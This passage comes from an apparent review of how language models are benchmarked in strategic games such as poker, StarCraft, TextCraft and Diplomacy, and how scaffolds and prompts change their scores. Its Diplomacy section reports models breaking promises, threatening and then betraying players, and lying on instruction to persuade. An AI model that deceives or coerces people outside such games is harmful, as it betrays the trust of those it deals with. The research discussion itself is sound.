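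Lin, Dai and colleagues went further with ToolPoker, which lets the model query the solver for a move. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples that included solver queries, then rewarded it for giving the solver's action, using the right format and running the tool successfully. They also trained a version of the same model on the solver's play but didn't let it consult the solver during games. The table shows how many chips each version lost over 100 games against a strong conventional program, either CFR+ in Leduc hold'em or the related DeepCFR in limit Texas hold'em.

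| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | −68.5 | −101.0 |
| Trained, no solver in play | −34.0 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | −5.0 |

Lin, Dai and colleagues attribute ToolPoker's small remaining losses to occasional errors in calling the solver. A solver playing against a copy of itself breaks even on average, so the model seems to add nothing to the solver's play. At best, the model here can pass on every move correctly.

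An evaluator can learn how much the model contributes to a system by removing it and testing what is left. Removing GPT-5.5 from PokerSkill more than doubles its losses. ToolPoker would play about as well without Qwen2.5-7B, but it would no longer explain its moves.

The same comparison matters when judging risk. If a poker cheat could do as well with a solver alone, the language model adds little danger, however well the combined system plays. A risk assessment therefore needs to compare the best system that includes the model with the best system that does not. GTOWizard beat all three models in the PokerSkill tests, so a cheat with access to a program that strong would have no reason to use any of them.

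### Tests in which models write the player

Some evaluators ask models to write a program, or bot, that plays for them. LLM Skirmish describes coding as the "superpower" of current models, so its strategy game, which models play through code, is designed to showcase that skill. If models perform best when they write code, a test of their best performance should let them do so.

*Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) had models write poker bots, refine them in five stages and enter them in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The top models' bots tended to play a balanced or aggressive game, while lower-ranked models' bots played more defensively.

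Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, ran 1,680 tournaments among eight models in six games, including poker and the tank game RoboCode. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, the models edit their programs in up to 30 steps, and then the programs compete. The models can read the logs of earlier games but not their opponent's code, and they retain only what they have saved in their own files. The scaffold lets a model run commands in a terminal and read the output, and contains nothing specific to any game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating, 1389, followed by GPT-5 with 1360.

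*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests newer models on the real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model has one hour to write a bot in C++, starting from one that only gathers resources. The model can compile its code, play practice games and read the results, but it cannot search the web. Nine models each produced five bots, and every bot played 18 games against each of 13 existing bots (ten competitive bots written by people and three demonstration bots).

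GPT-6 Astra had the best score in October 2026, but it won only about 19 of its 270 games (7%) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. McPheeters accepts that the one-hour limit is a factor, but adds that real bot tournaments are considerably harder than these matches, which used only three maps. GPT-6 Astra might still do much better with a week to work, so 7% is a poor estimate of the most it could achieve.

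The previous version of StarSkirmish ran every model in the same neutral harness with high reasoning effort. Version 0.2 runs each model in its own developer's coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, at the highest effort available. This brings the benchmark closer to testing each company's system at its best. McPheeters also changed the reasoning effort and the scoring, so the two sets of results do not show how much the new harnesses helped.

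### Do these tests measure programming or strategy?

A model that writes a bot to play a game might understand the game well and still lose because its code is slow or faulty. If this happens often, tests of this kind measure programming more than strategic capability.

StarSkirmish results partly support the objection. Models that score well on it also tend to score well on Vals IOI, a set of olympiad programming problems in C++, and on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning coding tasks. But not every kind of coding skill carries over. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full rank near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, but near the bottom of StarSkirmish. With only nine models, either pattern could change when McPheeters adds a few more.

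The best predictor of a model's StarSkirmish score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest bots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon played these bots early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing to them. Choosing hard opponents to learn from is a useful skill, but it is different from writing code or making good decisions within a game. It was not essential, since Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 out of 100, about level with Gemini 4 Argon, after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

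Yang and colleagues argue that the models they tested failed mainly at strategy. More than 85% of the models' terminal commands ran successfully, and models usually recovered from an error with the next command. When the researchers replaced their plain scaffold with one that had more coding tools, three models moved by at most two places on two ladders of human-written programs.

The models had much more trouble learning from the results. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits that neither the logs nor the model's own tests supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tested theirs in about a fifth.

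These findings show that the command line was not the main obstacle, but they do not separate strategic skill from programming skill, because software engineers also need to read logs, find the cause of a failure and test changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to both strategic reasoning and code quality. They also relied on GPT-5 to judge whether the evidence supported an edit, although GPT-5 was one of the competitors. Three of the researchers checked its judgements against human ones on 100 records of play.

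They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 won less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss, compared with 71% of all rounds, and conclude that models adapt poorly. But a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent, so some of this drop would appear even if the model adapted well.

The rankings in individual games are better evidence that performance depends on more than general programming skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by almost 300 points in Core War, where programs try to disable each other in a shared memory, but came fourth in poker, where GPT-5 came first. Part of the difference could still come from knowledge of how people usually write programs for each game.

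One variation of CodeClash tested strategic skill more directly by letting three models read the code their opponent had used in the previous round of Core War. That code fully described how the opponent had played. GPT-5 looked at it in only 12.8% of rounds, yet its win rate rose by 7.8 points to 74.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds, but its win rate fell by 1.8 points.

An evaluator could separate the two skills by having the same model play a game both directly and through a bot it wrote, against the same opponents. Lou and colleagues made this comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash in single-player games, where the programs did better than direct play. Neither CodeClash nor StarSkirmish makes this comparison for games with opponents.

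## The case for treating a score as belonging to model and scaffold together

No model can play a game without some interface, so even the simplest test measures the model and interface together, and changing either one can change the result. People who hold the third view conclude that every ranking compares pairs of model and scaffold. They want testers to vary both and publish the result for each combination.

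Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, make this argument for agents that carry out long tasks. They point out that readers use the same score to compare models, track progress in the field and choose a system to deploy. They consider only the last use well defined, because whoever deploys a system gets the model and the scaffold together. For comparing models, they accept either running every model in one fully described scaffold or running several models in several scaffolds and reporting how much each part contributes.

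ARC Prize's Standard harness uses the first design. Zhang, Xu and colleagues endorse such tests but warn that the resulting ranking holds only for the scaffold used.

### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

An evaluator who wants to test a model with minimal scaffolding has to decide what counts as the model. Several common settings are hard to classify as part of the model or part of the scaffold.

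The reasoning budget can be counted as part of the model or as a setting the tester chooses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort as two different models. *TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning effort as a setting to tune for each model, along with the scaffold's notepad. Either choice is reasonable, since the developer trains the model to reason at several levels but the tester picks the level. Choosing the same effort label for every model doesn't make their budgets equal. Artiles and colleagues tried four levels for GPT-6 Astra, from low to extra high, but only low and medium for Grok 4.6.

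Memory is harder to assign to either the model or the scaffold because some of it now sits on the developer's servers. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, when the server compacts a long conversation, it returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward. Outsiders can't read this item, so they can't check what it preserves. OpenAI could presumably raise scores by improving compaction without retraining the model. Compaction also works differently across models. OpenAI warns that on models 6.2 and later, reusing a compaction made with custom instructions can cause the service to drop later reasoning.

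*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls automatic compaction a standard feature of models sold through APIs, so a tester who switches it off is testing a setup that few customers use. But switching it on for every model affects some more than others. In the experiments for *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely triggered compaction because its conversations grew slowly.

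A cap on reply length can determine which version of a model takes part. Artiles and colleagues allowed 10,240 tokens per reply and excluded any reasoning level that hit this cap in more than 5% of calls. The cap rarely interrupted the tournament itself, with models reaching it in only 0.35% of turns. Its main effect was to rule out some of the longest reasoning beforehand. The researchers accept that some models might rank higher without it.

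Developers also supply their own command-line tools, such as Codex and Claude Code, which StarSkirmish now uses. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for coding agents, enters GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twice each, once in a common scaffold and once in the developer's own tool. A developer's tool is not always the best scaffold for its model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 configurations on three benchmarks and reports that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to another.

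Some scaffolds do most of the playing. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) describes a system for a cooperative version of Battleship. Adding a planning layer that never calls a language model raised the system's win rate by 24.1 percentage points over 54 games. A further layer called the model on only 4.3% of turns.

Evaluators can still compare models even though the boundary between model and scaffold is unclear, for example by agreeing to count everything a company supplies through its API as the model. But ARC Prize's two harnesses place that boundary differently, so GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on the same games.

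### Splitting a score into its parts

If testers run several models in several scaffolds, they can split each score into four parts:

score = μ + α + β + γ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is how far a model's average lies above or below μ, and the scaffold effect β is the same for a scaffold. The interaction γ is how much better or worse a particular pair scores than the sum of μ, α and β. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses these definitions for medical tasks and adds a term for differences between repeated runs.

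In this invented example, two models play the same opponents, first bare and then with a scaffold:

| | Bare | Scaffolded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Model B | 40 | 65 | 52.5 |
| Average | 50 | 63.5 | 56.75 |

Model A's effect is 61 − 56.75 = 4.25, and the scaffold's effect is 63.5 − 56.75 = 6.75. If the two effects simply added, A would score 56.75 + 4.25 + 6.75 = 67.75 with the scaffold. It actually scores 62, so the interaction is −5.75 for A with the scaffold, and it is +5.75 for B with the scaffold.

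Someone who tested only with the minimal interface would find A 20 points ahead of B, while someone who tested only with the scaffold would find B ahead by 3. A study of scaffolding that used only A would find that it hardly helps, while one that used only B would find a gain of 25 points. All four conclusions are correct for the conditions tested, but no single one is enough to predict the others. Averaged over both conditions, A leads by 8.5 points, but this is of little use for choosing a system, because the chosen model will run under one condition or the other.

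The size of an interaction also depends on which other models and scaffolds are in the table. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests ten models in seven scaffolds, reports an interaction of +4.62 points for GLM 5.3 Flash in a scaffold called Goose. Leaving one other model out of the calculation reduces it to +1.92. A reversal such as the one between A and B is firmer evidence because it depends on only four scores.

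### How often the ranking changes

Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim that among similarly strong models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks, with two runs for each pair. The simplest scaffold had no way to retry failed steps or check its work, while the fullest had both. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

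| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points. The models also ranked in a different order under each scaffold, but some of these reversals depend on gaps of only half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The researchers also chose models with similar scores and built scaffolds that differed widely, which makes the scaffold look more important relative to the model.

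*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from two public leaderboards for coding agents. Among the runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability on one leaderboard and 91% on the other. The scaffold accounted for 14% and 5%, and the particular pairing for 5% and 4%. The first leaderboard allowed 15 comparisons of two models in the same two scaffolds, and the models' order reversed between scaffolds in only 2 of them. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also reports a stable order for three models across three scaffolds on AI research tasks.

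These results are compatible, because Bulut's data include weak and strong models from several years. The model's share of the variation grows with the range of models tested. Scaffolds affect the ranking most when models are close in strength, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

The best evidence from a competitive game comes from *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 models designed simulated robots that try to push each other off a raised platform. Each model used three scaffolds. The first collected ten independent designs, the second returned match results to the model after each of ten attempts, and the third gave the model a workspace where it could run its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with each of the first two scaffolds but third in the workspace, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Fifteen models built their best robot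 with match feedback, four with independent designs and two in the workspace.

Each model had only three runs per scaffold and was represented by its best robot, so one lucky design could raise its ranking. The contest tests engineering as well as strategy.

### TextCraft

TextCraft, the game that Artiles and colleagues built, tests strategy more directly. Two players each command a whole side on a 32-by-32 grid, and a player wins by destroying the other's command centres. Workers gather resources, which a player can spend on more workers, new buildings or an army. Among the basic combat units, marauders are strong against soldiers, soldiers against strikers, and strikers against marauders. Players see only the area near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building.

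On each turn, both models receive a text description of what they can see and submit orders at the same time. Every model plays through the same scaffold, which explains the rules but gives no strategic advice. Artiles and colleagues first ran ten-game matches to choose each model's reasoning level, then ten more to decide whether it should have a notepad that carries over between turns.

The highest reasoning level tested won for 14 of the 18 models, but the notepad helped only three. Over all 180 notepad games, the side with the notepad won 61 and lost 114, so it probably hindered most models. The three exceptions could be due to luck. Each won seven of its ten games with the notepad, and an evenly matched player would win at least seven of ten about 17% of the time. Among 18 models, about three would do so even if the notepad made no difference.

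The chosen configurations then played a 900-game tournament, 100 games each. GPT-6 Astra won 96, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 82, Claude Opus 5 with 76 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 66. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with four. The researchers also gave nine of the models 200 questions about positions from real games. All nine answered at least 96% correctly, so difficulty reading the text does not explain the gaps in wins.

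Artiles and colleagues write that "the leaderboard ranks model–scaffold pairs and not models in the abstract", and that a different prompt, memory design or layout could change the order. The order is most likely to change in the middle of the table, where the error margins of Grok 4.6 in sixth place and Gemini 3.1 Pro in tenth overlap. Only a very large scaffold effect would move Astra or Haiku far.

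The tournament used only one basic scaffold, so it cannot measure how models and scaffolds interact, but two further experiments show how much an addition to the scaffold can matter. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol read records of Haiku's practice games against simple programs and wrote a short strategy handbook for it. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5, which finished ninth. With the final handbook, Haiku won 55% of 20 games against Sonnet. It won none against Sonnet with a handbook that Sol wrote from the rules alone, and no handbook helped it beat Opus. Sonnet had no handbook of its own, so nobody knows whether it would have regained its lead with one.

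The second experiment pitted teams of two models that could send each other messages against silent teams of the same two models. Messaging seemed to help Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won 15 games and lost 8, although that could be luck. Astra and Fable won only 6 of 24 games when they could send messages. They often agreed to save for another command centre while their armies fell behind. When the researchers replayed three of the lost games with 16 messages edited so that the teammate objected to this plan, the messaging team won all three.

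### How many games a scaffold comparison needs

Small experiments can easily miss a real scaffold effect or suggest one that does not exist. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Slay the Spire 2. The game is a single-player card game, so the study is relevant only to the method of comparing scaffolds.

The agent built by Cheng and colleagues won 3 of 10 games in its basic form and 6 of 10 when the scaffold also supplied written strategy guides. A standard significance test gives a *p* value of about 0.37, which means that if the guides made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Combining several versions of the scaffold gives 7 wins in 20 games without guides and 18 in 30 with them, but *p* is still about 0.15. Cheng and colleagues call the result directional and do not claim that it is statistically significant.

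If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 games under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. A typical game took about 80 minutes, so the test would take more than 100 hours of play, though many games can run at once.

Detecting an interaction takes more games because the tester has to compare two uncertain gains. Finding out whether a scaffold helps one model 30 points more than another would take roughly 80 games for each of the four pairs, or more than 300 in total. Detecting a 15-point difference would take about four times as many.

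Cheng and colleagues also gave two other models a set of guides and memories from Gemini 3.1 Pro's games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. These results suggest an interaction between model and scaffold, but each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any. Even much larger tests can be inconclusive. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports 156 banking cases for every pair of model and scaffold, and the test for an interaction still gave a *p* value of 0.07.

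### Whether testers can afford it

The obvious objection is cost. If TextCraft's 18 models each played in five scaffolds, there would be 90 model-scaffold pairs. A tournament in which every pair played every other ten times would take 40,050 games instead of 900, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $6.93 per game.

However, testers don't need to run every model in every scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a minimum of two models in two scaffolds, with everything else held constant. Bulut suggests running every new model in one reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. A statistical model can then use the overlap to estimate results for the pairs that nobody ran. In Bulut's tests, these estimates differed from the real success rate by 4 to 7 percentage points on average when the model and the scaffold had each appeared in other runs. That is accurate enough to separate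 models whose success rates are far apart, but not those with similar rates.

Shorter tests can also save money. Bulut found that 25 coding tasks, each chosen to match the agent's estimated ability, gave almost the same ranking as all 500. In a game, the opponent sets much of the difficulty, so the nearest equivalent is to match players with similar records, as TextCraft's tournament did. ArtifactArena saves money by keeping the finished robots, so the older models don't need to run again when a new model's robot fights them.

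Hardy and colleagues show that testers sometimes spend their money on the wrong thing. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would hold up fully under new conditions. On the agent benchmarks they studied, rankings of fixed pairs scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks has a limited effect on the second kind of ranking. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, its reliability would be

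M / (M + I/*n*)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance of the interaction and *n* is the number of scaffolds. Bulut's estimates for one leaderboard are M = 2.40 and I = 0.10, which gives 0.96 with a single scaffold. But if the models were so close that M was also 0.10, a single scaffold would give only 0.50, however many tasks the tester added. Four scaffolds would raise it to 0.80.

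Testers comparing closely matched models should therefore play some of their games in a second or third scaffold instead of playing them all in the first. Those who can test only one scaffold can still publish a full description of it, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues ask for in every benchmark submission.

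## What a low score can reflect besides weak strategy

A model can lose a strategic game for reasons other than weak strategy. It may write orders that the game engine rejects, work from a description of the position that it can't easily use, or be unwilling to attack or deceive in a game that rewards both. Evaluators who prefer a minimal interface expect differences in score to come mostly from differences in strategic capability, but these other problems also lower the win rate. Testers can't tell from the win rate alone which problem is responsible, so they have to change something in the test to find out.

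### The 2025 Diplomacy study

The most detailed evidence comes from Diplomacy. Its map of Europe has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied territory normally fails unless a second unit supports it.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general language models play the full game, messages included, without special training. The evaluated model always played France. Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six countries. Each evaluated model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and every game stopped by 1925. The score was

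years survived + supply centres held + years remaining if the model won

The published scores imply that years count from 1900. A France that survived to 1925 with only its three starting centres would score 25 + 3 = 28. One that won in 1920 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, came last with 29.4, little more than a player would get for surviving with its starting centres. The scores correlated (*r* = 0.65) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Higher-rated models may be better strategists, but the same correlation would appear if they only made fewer mistakes with the rules.

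The interface gave the models a lot of help. For each unit, it listed the possible moves, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres to capture. Each model also kept a private diary and rated its relationship with every other player, from enemy to ally.

### Orders that the game rejects

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. After a faulty order, the software tried again, and if that failed too, it made the unit hold its position. So a unit could stand still because the model chose to defend, wrote a faulty order, or took more than 30 seconds to reply.

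Even a few invalid orders can do a lot of damage, because an attack that needs two units fails if either order is invalid. Most models gave more invalid orders as their armies grew, but o3's invalid orders barely increased. Part of o3's high score may therefore come from writing valid orders more reliably.

To find out what was causing the errors, Duffy and colleagues replayed single moments of a game many times with different prompts, which used about one-eightieth as much text as playing whole games. Devstral-Small, which played every country, gave more successful orders when the researchers added a short list of possible moves, even though the prompt already contained those moves in a longer form. It also improved when they explained support orders and gave twelve examples, and when they removed the record of earlier orders, which had tended to influence its new ones. Giving a model more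 information therefore may not make an evaluation fairer.

Faulty orders can also look like dishonesty. The researchers had GPT-4o pick out the promises in each model's messages and judge whether the model's next orders kept them. Over eight games per model, Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2%. The four models tested broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units or plans, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

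Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most, but some of these betrayals may have been mistakes. A model can often stay neutral without giving any special order, but to support an ally's unit, it has to write a kind of order that models often got wrong. The prompt's list of possible orders also left out support for other players' units, and the researchers counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise.

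Rejected moves matter much more in some tests than in others. Illegal moves caused most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition, but in GENSTRAT, a newer benchmark, the software replaced at most 0.33% of moves with random ones.

### Whether a prompt reveals skill or supplies it

Many models held their positions far too often. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, although nobody can win Diplomacy without taking territory. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times to make the models attack more:

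| Prompt | Main additions | Mistral-Small's holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even failed attacks force enemies to defend | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Holding never wins; list the centres you will capture; more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with version 3. The sample is small, but luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The model was the same both times, so its first score badly understated how well it could play.

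Devstral-Small may well have been able to attack effectively before version 3 but needed a much stronger push to do so. The quoted parts of version 3 contain no plan for France and no advice about which neighbour to attack, so the model had to choose its own targets and coordinate its own units, and it did this well enough to win. Version 3 also added little new information about strategy, because the published standard prompt already includes the advice to "expand aggressively" and avoid holding.

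On the other hand, knowing when to attack is a large part of playing Diplomacy well. The researchers saw that the models held too often, found that this was losing them games, and added a correction to the prompt. Under Kaggle's rules for its own harnesses, this would probably count as coaching. The extra examples may also have helped the model write valid orders, since Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18% more often with version 3.

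Most likely, the researchers supplied one strategic judgement, that France should attack, and the model supplied the rest. How much each part contributed is unclear because version 3 changed several things at once. A more informative test would include positions where holding is the right choice, to distinguish a model that understood the advice from one that would attack regardless. The benchmark's opponents were too weak to test this. Small models often hold more than half their units in place, so constant attacks may work well against them but badly against a stronger player.

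*To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Duffy's later article for his employer, the media company Every, describes more Diplomacy games. An aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the plain prompt, while o3 did best overall. Testing with only the plain prompt would have made GPT-5 look like a poor Diplomacy player, when much of its problem was how it responded to that prompt.

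### How the position reaches the model

Most of the evidence on how descriptions affect play comes from single-player games, so it concerns reading a position and acting on it rather than outwitting an opponent. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests 13 models on six such games, including Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros. Among models that can read images, 40% of runs without a scaffold did no better than random play, while 86.7% of runs with the scaffold beat random play.

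In Sokoban and 2048, the researchers also tested the scaffold's two main parts separately: a perception module, which gives the model the board as a text table, and a memory module, which adds recent moves and written lessons from them. These are some of the average scores over three runs:

| Game and model | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
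| Sokoban, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048, o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| 2048, GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| 2048, Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini's low score came largely from trouble reading the picture. Adding the text table quadrupled its score, while adding memory did not change it. GPT-4o still scored zero with both modules, so it had some other problem, probably with planning.

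Random play averages 100.4 in the game 2048. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick scored far below that without help and close to it with the memory module. The module did not make them good at the game, but it seems to have stopped them from doing something self-defeating, such as repeating a move that had no effect.

The memory results may partly reflect o3's skill, because o3 wrote the lessons for every model. A weaker model could improve because it had a record of its moves or because a stronger model was advising it, and *LMGAME-BENCH* doesn't separate these effects.

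There is less evidence from games with opponents. On GameTheAI, a small hobby site where models play simple two-player games, the text version of a model ranked above the image version in 12 of 16 model families. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

A tester can check whether a model understands the description of a position by asking it questions about the position, as Artiles and colleagues did for TextCraft. The models they questioned made very few mistakes, so an unreadable description is unlikely to explain a poor TextCraft result. A model might still overlook an important fact during play that it could report when asked.

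### Ability and inclination

A model that never betrays an ally may not see the opportunity, or it may see it and decline. A low score can therefore reflect a model's inclination (what it tends to do when nobody pushes it either way) as well as its ability (how well it can play when it tries to win). Developers train models to be honest and helpful, which could plausibly hold them back in a game that rewards lying. When Every launched its Diplomacy project in June 2025, it asked whether models built as faithful assistants would keep their word or lie to win.

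A single win rate does not distinguish between what a model will actually do and what it could do if a user told it to be ruthless. A company choosing a model to negotiate for it needs to know the first, while someone judging risk needs to know the second.

Duffy and colleagues tested whether inclination affected the scores of their two best players. A country's neighbours usually turn against it as its army grows, but o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it was winning. The researchers suspected that this made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. When they reran the test without messages between players, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be luck (*p* = 0.79), to 3.1, which probably isn't (*p* = 0.021).

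This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tested each lead separately and did not test whether the lead had grown. The two *p* values imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points, so the growth of 2.45 points has a standard error of about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a change that large more than a third of the time.

Even if the change is real, it may reflect Kimi-K2's play and have little to do with o3's loyalty. Kimi-K2 used messages to bully weaker players. In one game, it threatened Italy until Italy agreed to its demands, then invaded anyway. Kimi-K2 couldn't make such threats without messages, so it may have played worse while o3 played the same.

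Removing messages from Diplomacy also removes a skill the game is meant to test. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied messages from online games between people. They measured eight tactics, such as building rapport and apologising, and found that players who used any one of them more tended to gain more supply centres. Discussing specific moves correlated most strongly with these gains, at 0.24. Players in strong positions may talk more, so the correlations don't prove that the tactics work. Still, without messages, researchers can't tell whether a model failed because it negotiates badly or because it keeps promises that it should break.

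### Cooperation in simple games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses the standard version, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

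Affonso's players met for ten rounds and knew when the game would end. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a player who wants the most points should defect. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so at equilibrium both players defect throughout.

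But equilibrium play can do badly against real opponents. One such opponent might play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, a player who always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. One who always cooperates earns 10 × 3 = 30, and one who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 27 + 5 = 32. A tester therefore can't treat a high or low cooperation rate as a measure of skill.

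Affonso tested 25 models on 38 well-known games and collected 826,990 decisions. In the games about cooperation, the models' cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their behaviour over the ten rounds also differed:

- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth.
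- Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at first and still did so 56.9% of the time in the tenth round.

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the most profitable way to play against tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up points by cooperating in the last round, either because it did not work out that defecting was safe or because it preferred to cooperate. Affonso leans towards the second explanation because fairness and mutual benefit often came up in the Claude models' reasoning. He accepts, though, that the models may not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

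The sample prompt in Affonso's paper lists the points for each outcome but has no instruction to earn as many as possible. A model that gives weight to the other player's points as well as its own is not making a mistake under those instructions. Affonso planned tests with different stated goals but did not run them at scale.

The 48-fold gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates is also less precise than it appears. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, with five trials each. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on which opponents it faced. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent cooperated,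 so the two models clearly behave differently.

Affonso also found much smaller differences in games about competition and coordination, and concluded that models have converged on competitive rationality. But these games were short and familiar, and similar average bids or choices don't show that the models are equally skilled. In TextCraft, a longer game, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was very large.

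### Changing the instructions

The most direct way to separate ability from inclination is to give the model a goal and see whether its play changes. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote strategies for repeated games, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. The selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round, and the models explained that there was no future cooperation left to encourage. Models can therefore reason this way when given a selfish goal, which makes it more likely that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round from inclination rather than inability, although writing a strategy in advance is a different task from choosing round by round.

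Duffy and colleagues used instructions in a similar way to test persuasion. They set up a position in which every other country, played by Mistral-Small, was Turkey's enemy, then told the model playing Turkey how to win them over, for example by reasoning, apologising or lying. Lies improved another country's attitude in 11% of attempts, and both lying and apologising worked better than reasoned argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely improved attitudes with any ordinary method. Since the researchers had told every model to lie, GPT-4.1-mini's failure to lie successfully probably reflects a lack of ability more than reluctance.

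A low score can reflect how a model interprets its instructions. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models and found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. One plausible reason is that "rational" could mean defecting, as the equilibrium requires, or cooperating to earn more over the whole game. If so, a tester who added the word to every prompt would be giving the models different goals.

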